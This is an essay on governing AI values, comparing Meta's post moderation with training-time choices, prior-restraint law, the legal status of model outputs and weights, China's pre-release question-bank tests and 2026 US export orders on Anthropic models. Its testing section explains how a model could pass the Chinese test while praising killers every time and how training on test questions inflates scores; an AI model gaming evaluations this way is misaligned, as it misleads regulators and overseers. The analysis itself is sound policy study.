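# Moderating Posts and Governing the Values Trained into AI Models

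## How posts are moderated and how values enter a model

Content moderation is how an online service decides whether to leave a user's post up, show it to fewer people, attach a warning or take it down. It developed around social networks, as did most of the procedures people now expect from it, such as published rules, a way to complain and an appeal.

AI chatbots raise a related problem. ChatGPT and its competitors mainly generate text rather than host what users have written. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that composes a new answer to each message. During training, before users ask anything, the developer settles most of what the model will refuse, defend or condemn. "Values" here means only the regularities in what a model's answers favour or condemn and in what it declines to answer. Someone who objects to a model's values cannot simply point to a post, so it is harder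 to identify what they object to.

One rule will do for both cases: do not praise a mass murderer.

### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a Facebook user posts a photo of a man who shot five strangers dead, with the caption "He did what had to be done", and another user reports the post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a policy called *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*. It prohibits glorifying the perpetrators of violent events that Meta has designated. An attack counts as multiple-victim violence if it causes at least three deaths or serious injuries. Glorification includes any claim that the violence had a moral, political or logical justification that makes it acceptable, and one of Meta's examples is "Hitler did nothing wrong." News reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation are allowed, but the person posting has to make the intent clear. If it is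 unclear, Meta removes the post by default. The caption on our photograph looks like an easy case. Without a caption, the photograph would be harder to judge, but Meta might still remove it.

Users report some posts to Meta, but according to Meta's *Detecting violations*, the company's software removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it, and more than 15,000 reviewers work through the rest in over 80 languages. Some services also scan material as it is uploaded, but a post is usually already public when moderation starts. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, for example, says the company removes glorification "when we become aware of it". Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced that automated systems would start reviewing content first for every type of violation and would delete it where a violation was extremely likely. Reviewers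 would spend more time on appeals and less on minor reports about posts that few people see.

If the photograph reaches a reviewer, that person opens it, reads the caption and compares both with the policy. This is less reliable than it sounds. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, a talk to researchers, Willner (2024) estimated that a reviewer making a thousand decisions a day can use a policy of five or six pages at most. Reviewers work from a rough version of the rules they have absorbed, and mostly cannot explain their decisions the next day. He recalled an exercise in which twelve full-time Facebook employees, each with a year in the job, separately sorted child sexual abuse material into categories. They agreed about 40% of the time. This figure is his recollection, not a published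 measurement, but one would expect agreement to come easily on this subject.

Meta then decides how to respond. It groups its responses as "remove, reduce and inform", and it also counts strikes against accounts and can restrict them. If Meta removes the photograph, it tells the uploader, who can appeal. Meta introduced these appeals in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) for posts removed for nudity and sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence, and promised that a person would review the decision, typically within 24 hours. If the appeal succeeds, Meta may restore the post. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) lists these "restores" among the company's quarterly figures, along with appeals and an estimate of how much violating content is on the service.

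Throughout this process, the person making the report, the reviewer and the uploader can all look at the same stored photograph and caption. An item here means a single existing post, image or answer that someone can inspect.

### How a model composes an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. If $x$ is the user's prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

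$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

All the answers a model could give to a set of prompts, each with its probability, make up its output distribution.

When a user asks whether the gunman was a hero, a model might give "No" a probability of 0.96 as the first token, "Many" 0.02 and "Yes" 0.001, with the remainder spread over all other tokens (these numbers are invented). About one in a thousand answers to that prompt would then begin with "Yes". An answer that begins with "Many" could go on to say that many people were appalled or that many admire him. An operator can make the sampling favor likelier tokens, up to always choosing the likeliest one. Identical prompts will then tend to get identical answers, but answers can still vary across users because they word the question differently.

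Even a single prompt has too many possible answers to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{100}=10^{500}$ possible replies of exactly 100 tokens (a short paragraph). Nearly all of those are gibberish, but even with only three sensible continuations at each step, there would be $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, replies. A machine that read a billion replies a second would need more than $10^{21}$ times the age of the universe to get through them.

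There is also no single correct answer against which to judge the others. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) at Google Research point out that an image generator can properly respond to a prompt with an enormous range of results that all respect what the user wanted. A developer who doesn't want a model to praise murderers can make some answers less likely and others more likely, or block bad ones before they reach the user, but cannot go through all the possible answers and remove the bad ones.

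### Where the rule sits in a model

There are several places to do that. They differ in who controls them, how quickly they change and who can look inside.

| Layer | Who decides | How fast it can change | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text from which the model learns | The developer | Slowly, since a change means retraining | Mostly the developer's staff |
| Written specification: a document on how the model should behave | The developer | An edit is quick; its effect on the model has to wait for training | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
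| Post-training: later training that shapes refusals and expressed views | The developer, with the people or models that grade answers | A further training run | The developer's staff |
| Weights: the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds | Nobody number by number; training sets them | Through further training, or by switching to another version | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
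| System prompt: instructions placed before the user's message | The operator, meaning whoever runs the product | At once, by editing text | The operator, and users if the operator publishes it |
| Output filter: a separate program that blocks or replaces answers | The developer or the operator | Quickly, without retraining the model | Whoever runs it; users notice only the effect |

A developer could shape a model's values through its training data, for example by removing killers' manifestos and fan pages about them. Hao and colleagues note that leaving out a type of material may substantially limit a model's ability to produce it, but they call this approach cumbersome because it requires new data or expensive filtering of the old, and then retraining. It is also a crude way to instill values, because a model that was never trained on propaganda will probably be worse at explaining what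 is wrong with it.

A written specification states the rule explicitly. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), contains a close relative of our rule, that the model may not produce anything that "praises, endorses, or aids" a violent extremist agenda. The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building on the model may override it. In the accompanying examples, the model answers a question about ISIS factually, but refuses to write an ISIS recruiting pamphlet and offers to explain how such pamphlets work. A pamphlet with a disclaimer on top still violates the rule. Because the wording covers only extremist agendas, it leaves out a man who kills five strangers for no cause, though his case seems to fall within the rule's purpose. Someone has to decide what the model should learn about him.

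A fairly large group shapes the Model Spec at OpenAI. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI issued a new edition on 29 October 2026, just over ten weeks after the one of 18 August. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition dropped most of the detailed guidance on style and arranged the rest around five values, including honesty and the reduction of harm. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company conceded in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent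 at center of updated AI model guidelines* that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A critic who quotes the specification is therefore quoting what OpenAI intends, which helps to show whether a bad answer is a fault or a policy but doesn't show what the model will do.

Post-training is supposed to close that gap. In the common method, reinforcement learning, people or other models grade sample answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like those with high grades more likely. Willner observes that this grading is the same sorting task that moderators do, with the same weaknesses.

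When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, it told them to remove anything else that was "sexually explicit", and one moderator began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands. Graders who work from a rule about praise will face similar problems of interpretation, such as whether it is praise to write that a gunman was a devoted father. A wrong reading in moderation affects one post, but in post-training it also shifts the odds of later answers that nobody has graded.

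OpenAI lists other reasons why its models depart from the specification. Training lags behind the text and sometimes teaches the opposite of the specified behavior. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave incorrectly in a new situation. Finally, training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors".

Training produces a set of weights, which contains no written rule such as "do not praise a mass murderer". The weights that make such praise unlikely also help the model write grammatically, discuss history and do everything else it does, so there is no single line that a critic could cite or the developer could delete.

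The last two layers, the system prompt and the output filter, sit outside the model's weights. A museum that runs a chatbot for visitors could use the system prompt to have it discuss killers' writings soberly and at length, and could change that instruction the same afternoon. xAI's instructions to its chatbot Grok are the best-known example of how much a system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. An output filter checks what the model has produced without changing the model. Filters on users' requests work in a similar way and can be crude. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) recounts that the image generator Midjourney for a time refused any prompt containing the word "cervix".

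### Where the moderator's procedure loses its object

Now take the rule along the photograph's route again, this time as a training choice.

User reports are the first part of post moderation that doesn't carry over to models. When the developer decides how the model should treat murderers, there is no answer yet to report. After release, a user can flag an answer that praises the gunman, but the flag identifies only one of the many answers the model could give, and the next person to ask may get a quite different one.

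The reviewer of the photograph asks whether one caption breaks the rule, while a reviewer of the training choice has to ask how often the model's answers would break it, and over which prompts. A single bad answer is enough to prove that the model can produce praise, but the reviewer learns almost nothing from a single good one.

In practice, the loss matters most for removal. When Meta deletes the photograph, that copy is gone, but deleting the chatbot's answer from a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The same question is just as likely to produce the same praise tomorrow, perhaps in other words. To make that less likely, someone has to change one of the layers in the table, which will usually affect other answers too. For example, training a model not to praise killers may also make it less likely to give a history lesson that quotes their admirers.

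Notice and appeal depend on a particular person having lost something specific. When Meta removes a photograph, it can tell the uploader and later put the photograph back. When a developer trains a model away from a kind of answer, the answers that will no longer appear were never written or stored anywhere. A refusal at least shows a user that a request has failed. If the developer later regrets the choice, it can train the model again, but this produces a new distribution of answers rather than restoring what was taken away.

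*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, observes, "There is no post to take down." It also argues that most of the money spent on safety should go to training. The essay appeared on the blog of Forum AI, a company that evaluates model answers, which is mostly training-related work. That business interest is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the recommendation, but not to the observation.

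### Where the contrast weakens

Large platforms do not really work like a court that hears one case after another, although the description so far has made them look that way. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued this most forcefully. Her *Governing Online Speech* (2021) begins with Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. The automated systems enforcing the ban also hampered volunteers sewing masks for medical staff, while some scammers' advertisements got through. Douek argues that at the scale of a large platform, any rule will block some legitimate posts and miss some harmful ones, so platforms must decide which errors they prefer and how many to accept.

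Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that overseeing platforms by giving users ever more individual review produces "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter are made before any single case arises. A published reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, disputes her portrait of earlier scholarship, but her point about errors does not depend on that portrait, and Meta's move to automated review in 2020 fits it well. Whoever sets how certain the software must be before it deletes a post decides what will happen to a great many future posts, which is uncomfortably close to what a developer does in post-training.

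Still, each error counted in a platform's error rate involves a particular post and uploader, and a reviewer can correct it without changing the software. A model's developer has no such way to restore a single answer that training has wrongly made improbable.

The contrast is also weaker on the model's side, because each answer becomes an item once the model gives it. It has fixed wording, a time and usually a reader, who can copy it or complain about it. If the reader posts it on Facebook, Meta can review it under the same policy as the photograph. An output filter can check the answer before the user sees it, although the Forum AI essay notes that most teams show the answer while the check is still running. Every step of the moderator's procedure can apply to that one answer, but the chance that the next user gets a similar one still depends on the weights, the prompt and any filter.

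## Whether choosing values in training is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government restriction that takes effect before expression reaches the public, and US courts are more hostile to it than to almost any punishment that comes later. A company that chooses the values of its own model does not legally impose a prior restraint, because the First Amendment binds the government and not private companies. Training still resembles one in its timing, because training a model not to praise a mass murderer makes that praise unlikely before anyone has asked for it. The difficult cases start when officials choose the values or decide whether a model may be released.

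### Four Supreme Court cases

In 1927 a Minnesota judge shut down the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and blamed Jews for the city's crime. State law allowed judges to close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck that law down by five votes to four. Anyone the paper had libeled could still sue over what it had printed, but the state could not ban future issues. The Court left room for exceptions, but Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) say in *Intentionally Unintentional* that courts have accepted very few, on grounds such as obscenity, incitement to violence and national security.

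In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found a system of prior restraint even though there was no formal ban. A Rhode Island commission on youth morality wrote to a book distributor, listed titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books, and he sent them back to the publishers. The Court rejected the commission's claim that it was only giving advice, and wrote that any system of prior restraint comes before it with "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

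The Court has sometimes let officials review material first, provided they follow a strict procedure. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that it would have granted a license. Under Maryland's law, if the censors refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court, and the film stayed off the screen however long that took. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) held that a licensing scheme for films needs three safeguards:

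1. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove the opposite.
2. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the license or go to court. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only keep things as they are, and only briefly.
3. The court has to reach a final decision promptly.

The best-known case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), over the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing it and lost six to three in the Supreme Court because it had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. By then, lower courts had kept the *Times* from printing further installments for about two weeks. That is a long time for a newspaper, but few cases reach a Supreme Court decision nearly that quickly.

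### Why stopping speech can be worse than punishing it

It isn't obvious why it should matter so much whether the law acts before or after publication. An editor who expects ruinous libel damages may drop a story as surely as one under a court order.

Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, approach the puzzle with a thought experiment. A is about to assault B, and you can press a button that painlessly makes A lose interest. You seem to have no reason not to press it, since B avoids the assault and A avoids prison. Now suppose a second button prevents all assaults. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, so this button also prevents comforting hugs and slaps on the back. When the law is enforced after the fact, a prosecutor can choose not to charge someone for a hug, but pressing the button removes that choice.

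Chiao and Harel call this a problem of fit, meaning how closely a rule matches the conduct people want to stop. A rule against praising murderers fits rather badly. In 1856, John Brown and his men killed five pro-slavery settlers at Pottawatomie Creek in Kansas. Three years later, after Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry, Thoreau gave a speech praising him. A model that learned the rule too literally would refuse to help anyone write that speech today.

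Thoreau's speech also illustrates what Chiao and Harel call normative adaptation. Deciding whether to punish someone for breaking a norm gives people an occasion to ask whether the norm is still right, and they don't get that occasion if nobody can break it.

Prevention is still sometimes appropriate. Chiao and Harel accept that the volume of online speech (over 500 hours of video reach YouTube every minute) justifies a lot of work on detailed rules in advance. They favor prevention for narrowly defined, high-stakes acts that nearly everyone agrees about. By that standard, training a model to refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent is a good use of prevention, while training it to take a side on whether some killing was justified is a much worse one.

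Lawyers noticed the resemblance between automated moderation and prior restraint before chatbots were common. Chiao and Harel classify software that aims to keep prohibited posts off a platform as prevention. They cite the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, who called online moderation "a vast system of prior restraint" and also considered it indispensable. Training intervenes even earlier than an upload filter, before there is a post to block.

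### Four ways to decide what a model will say

One can draw four questions from the cases to ask about any restriction. For a model, the answers depend mostly on who chooses its values.

| Act | Is the state acting? | Does it stop expression before it appears? | Who has to justify it? | When can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company chooses its own model's values | No | Yes | Nobody, in law | Not on First Amendment grounds |
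| A government dictates the values | Yes | Yes, once training takes effect | The government, if the answers count as speech | When someone challenges the rule |
| An official presses a company to add a filter | Yes, if the pressure amounts to coercion | Yes | Whoever sues must first prove the coercion | Only if someone finds out and sues |
| A government requires a license to release weights | Yes | Yes, for the whole model | The developer, unless the law puts the burden on the agency | Whenever the licensing law allows; under *Freedman*, promptly |

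A company training its own model acts much like a censor, because its staff choose the model's values in advance and a user who disagrees gets no hearing. *Near* and *Freedman* do not protect that user, since both restrain only officials. The First Amendment may even protect the company's choices. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that selecting training data and setting guardrails are editorial decisions. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed platforms' right to decide which posts to carry. If he is right, a law requiring a developer to change its model's values would have to survive First Amendment review.

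A user whose chatbot won't call the gunman a hero can type the sentence himself and post it, or try another model, while the publisher of the *Saturday Press* was under a court order. This difference would shrink if most people relied on two or three models with similar training. Prior restraint doctrine would still not apply to private companies, so the remedy would have to come from competition or new legislation.

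Our rule about murderers becomes much more suspect if the government imposes it instead of the company. A law that lets a model condemn a killing but not praise it favors one side, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that the ban on viewpoint discrimination also applies to restrictions on AI, chiefly because people have a right to read and hear things. He concedes that whether this right covers what they want to hear from an AI is still an open question. As an example of a government dictating values, he cites Chinese draft rules from 2023 that required companies to reflect "socialist core values" and forbade negative statements about the nation's leaders.

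American rules are much milder. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in its newsletter *ED redraws the rules, California targets chatbots* that a new California law regulates chatbots' conversations with suspected minors and "vaguely restricts what models can say". In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) considers the documents that encode a model's values the most effective place to influence its behavior, but warns that a government regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment.

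A law like this is close to a prior restraint if officials inspect a model before its release, but formally a punishment if they only fine the developer for bad answers. The distinction is weak for models because a developer avoids fines mainly by making the whole model more cautious. Barthold points to *Smith v. California* (1959), where the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop. Under such a rule, he would have stocked fewer books, and his customers would have lost access to lawful ones. A developer fined for each bad answer is in much the same position, except that its model can give far more answers than a shop has books, and the developer has never read them.

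In the closest court case so far, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sued the Department of Defense in March 2026 for labeling the company a "supply chain risk", according to the news outlet SAN (2026). Anthropic called the label retaliation for its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A coalition of groups supporting Anthropic argued that requiring Claude to express ideas the company doesn't wish to express is compelled speech. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. SAN reports her finding that Anthropic would probably win on retaliation, but a company can suffer retaliation for its own statements whether or not its model's answers are speech.

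Informal pressure is harder to detect. Suppose an official calls a company, asks for a filter on some subject and mentions a pending contract. *Bantam Books* covers this if the request amounts to a threat. The distributor in *Bantam Books* complied, but the publishers sued because their books had disappeared from sale. A filtered answer has no publisher to sue over it, and the company may prefer to keep the official happy. Users will see at most a refusal and won't learn who asked for it.

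OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of how much officials can get by asking. SAN, drawing on the *Guardian*, reports that OpenAI agreed to ship the model first to a small group of partners, with the government approving access customer by customer. Two White House offices made the request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' approval even for this limited release. Altman told his staff that he doesn't want to work this way long term. The requests concerned who could use the model, and there is no sign that officials wanted to change its answers. But an official who can delay customers' access to a model is also well placed to ask the company to filter what it says.

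### Whether a model's answers are speech

All of this matters much less if a model's answers are nobody's speech. Prior restraint doctrine would then have little to protect, and the government could dictate the answers fairly freely.

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, agrees that a chatbot has no rights and apparently no self to express. He argues that the rights belong to the company, readers and users. The company shapes the answers, much as a publisher sets the direction of a newspaper. Readers have a right to receive information. Users write with chatbots, which makes a chatbot a tool for speech, like a camera.

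In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues most strongly against the claim that outputs are the companies' speech. A system like ChatGPT is meant to be able to say nearly anything, including much that its makers have never considered and would reject. Salib compares the makers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' own expression. Users who ask a question want to hear something new, so the answer is no more their speech than another person's reply would be.

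Some of the justices have similar doubts. Justice Barrett asked in *Moody* whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide what is hateful. Volokh replies that developers train models to favor some kinds of content and inhibit others, so the models' answers at least partly reflect the developers' outlook.

Volokh seems to have the better argument about the values that developers deliberately train into a model. Atkinson and colleagues think virtually no output of the large general-purpose models is protected speech, but even they accept that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs the model toward a particular output. They add that an "insignificant filter" would not be enough. When a model refuses to write an ISIS recruiting pamphlet because OpenAI's specification forbids it, the refusal is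 much closer to a statement by the company than an answer about how long to boil pasta, which is not OpenAI's message in any useful sense.

The argument about readers is broader because it doesn't depend on what the company meant. Barthold's best example is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold a Chinese communist magazine unless the addressee sent in a card requesting it, and the Court struck down the requirement as a limit on the addressee's own rights. Barthold concludes that the effect on the reader matters regardless of where the text came from.

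The obvious reply is that people wrote that magazine. Atkinson and colleagues argue that there is no speech without a speaker who intends to communicate, and therefore nothing that anyone has a right to receive. The law professor Alexander Tsesis makes a similar argument in a November 2026 paper. He argues in the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), that language models entirely lack intention and reason, and that this matters to whether the First Amendment covers what they generate.

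Volokh has a good answer to this. If a state forbade AI answers that criticize the government or discuss abortion, its citizens would lose arguments they might have found persuasive. Their loss would be the same whether or not anyone had intended to communicate.

Salib agrees that the First Amendment protects people's interest in listening even to a speaker without rights, but says that courts apply less demanding tests to laws that burden that interest. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, while intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a substantially related means. Salib and Volokh therefore disagree less than the title of Salib's article suggests, and mostly about how strong the government's reasons must be. Salib worries that courts applying strict scrutiny would strike down laws meant to stop AI systems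 from helping people cause pandemics or carry out cyberattacks. A law that made chatbots flatter the president would be hard to defend under either test.

Courts have barely begun to address the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with one of its characters. The company invoked the First Amendment, but a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks this is plainly wrong. The parties later settled, so no higher court will review the ruling.

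### Encryption, weights and licenses

The question is even harder for model weights, because people don't read them. The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption. In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and SAN recounts that the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a license first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech.

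President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive export list in November 1996. Three years later, in *Bernstein*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the remaining export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules again, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. *Bernstein* is often cited for the claim that code is speech, but the withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent.

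In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but applied only intermediate scrutiny to the export rules because they targeted what the code does. Weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection than source code under this test. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transfer of weights because of the dangerous capabilities they enable, whatever they might express. The best reply, from another Lawfare article, is that language models are made from expression and for expression, and so have a claim to count as "pure speech", though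 the article acknowledges that this is contestable. This reply is more persuasive against a law aimed at a model's opinions than against one aimed at its knowledge of pathogens.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Mark and Scher examine a licensing system that would require developers to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access to it, as makers of aircraft and drugs already do for their products. They expect courts to uphold such a system even if models are speech, because courts would treat it as an administrative prior restraint with enough procedural safeguards.

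A plan to classify AI research would fare worse, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), because it would be a classic prior restraint and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The institute behind the paper describes it as a starting point outside the institute's usual expertise. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less hopeful about federal power and thinks the Court's rulings leave little room for rules on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

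The burden of proof complicates the comparison with aircraft, because an aircraft maker has to prove that its design is safe, whereas under *Freedman* the censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. If weights count as speech, an agency that wants to stop a release would probably have to go to court and prove that it is dangerous.

The government already has something close to a licensing system, without most of these safeguards. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, writes that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. A developer that may not have seen the rules would have trouble persuading a judge that officials misapplied them. When an export order in June made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models, The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t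 hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the controls "a prior restraint or a licensing system". But SAN reports that the lawsuit challenged the order only over what the export law covers, so the court may not rule on the speech question.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system that licenses model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* summarizes his argument that a test case under the present export controls would be risky for everyone. If the government lost, it could not regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, and if it won, officials could restrict models with few checks.

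*Freedman* allows a short hold while a judge decides, which addresses an objection officials might raise, that court review would slow down an urgent decision. The objection is partly right, since a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Mark and Scher have a related worry, that ordinary agency procedure can't keep up with AI. Vagle's approach would also do little harm if weights turn out not to be speech, because the government would only have given developers a fairer hearing than the Constitution required.

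The *Freedman* safeguards assume that the censor and the judge can examine the disputed work. Maryland's censors could watch a whole film. Even with a model's weights, an agency could not read every answer the model might give, so it would have to rely on tests.

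## Testing and approving a model before release

An authority that tests a model before release uses the model's score on a set of questions to judge how it will answer all others. China publishes the size of its tests and the scores a model needs to pass. The United States began reviewing models in 2026 but has kept its criteria secret.

### China's question banks

China's test comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that is usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the 2024 document set out how to do the security assessment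 that China's rules on generative AI require. The new standard supports the filings that companies make under those rules and mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under violations of "socialist core values", among them subversion, harm to the national image and the promotion of terrorism or violence. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the other 14 range from leaking trade secrets and defamation to unreliable medical information. To test for them, a company needs three banks of questions:

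- At least 2,000 questions to test whether answers contain any of the risks, with 50 or more on each of the 17 risks about socialist values or discrimination and 20 or more on each of the others.
- At least 500 questions that the model must refuse, with 20 or more on each of those 17 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health.

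If a company worried about political trouble trained its model to decline every question about China, the model would fail the must-answer bank, which includes questions about Chinese history. Under the main test, its answers must also avoid harming the national image. Together, the two refusal banks constrain the model's refusal boundary (the line between requests it answers and those it declines) by limiting both excessive and insufficient refusal.

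The company must update these banks at least once a month, and repeat its in-house assessment after any important update to the model.

### A hypothetical filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. Its scores are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks are the standard's minimums.

| Test | Questions drawn | Pass mark | Chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 931 |
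| The same, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 948 |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 288 refused |
| Questions it must answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 11 refused |

The chatbot passes, although the human checkers found 69 unacceptable answers. Ordinary users should see far fewer bad answers, because the question bank concentrates on risky subjects and the standard scores the model's output before any filtering.

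A more serious weakness is that all 31 risks share one pass mark. Suppose the chatbot praises mass murderers whenever a question prompts it to, and every question on promoting violence does so. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank are on promoting violence, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. Failing them all lowers the model's score by 2.5 percentage points. The must-refuse bank might have 20 among its 500 questions, so a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and a model that answered them all could still refuse 96% of the sample. If it did well on everything else, it would probably pass both tests even though it broke our rule every time.

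### What a pass proves about other questions

Because the company draws its sample at random, the score is a fair estimate for the whole bank, within a margin of error. It is not an estimate for the questions users will ask, because nobody drew the bank at random from those. The rate of bad answers that users get is

$$r = w\,b + (1-w)\,u$$

where $w$ is the share of users' questions that resemble the bank, $b$ is the failure rate on those questions and $u$ is the failure rate on all the others. The filing puts $b$ at about 0.07. If one question in a hundred resembles the bank, the tested part contributes 0.0007, or seven bad answers in every 10,000. The rest depends on $u$, which the test did not measure. It is probably tiny for questions about boiling pasta, but it could be high for a massacre that happened last week, or for a request to write a film monologue in the killer's voice.

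The score may also overstate how well the model behaves. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but its test method doesn't require the scored questions to be new to the model. A model trained on the test questions will do better on them than on others. Monthly updates to the bank help, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions must change or how many times to ask each one. If the model praises the killer in one answer out of five, a tester who asks only once will usually miss the problem.

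A pass is still decent evidence that the company has worked on the subjects the state cares about. It is less certain how closely the state checks that work. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that published the English translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### The suspension of Fable 5

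The American system began with an executive order on advanced AI models, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the order also called for a voluntary program through which developers of these models would work with the government before release. Fortune (2026) quotes the order's statement that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

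Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a mandatory power to order Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, which sent some risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model as Fable 5 and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and researchers, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need the government's permission to export the two models.

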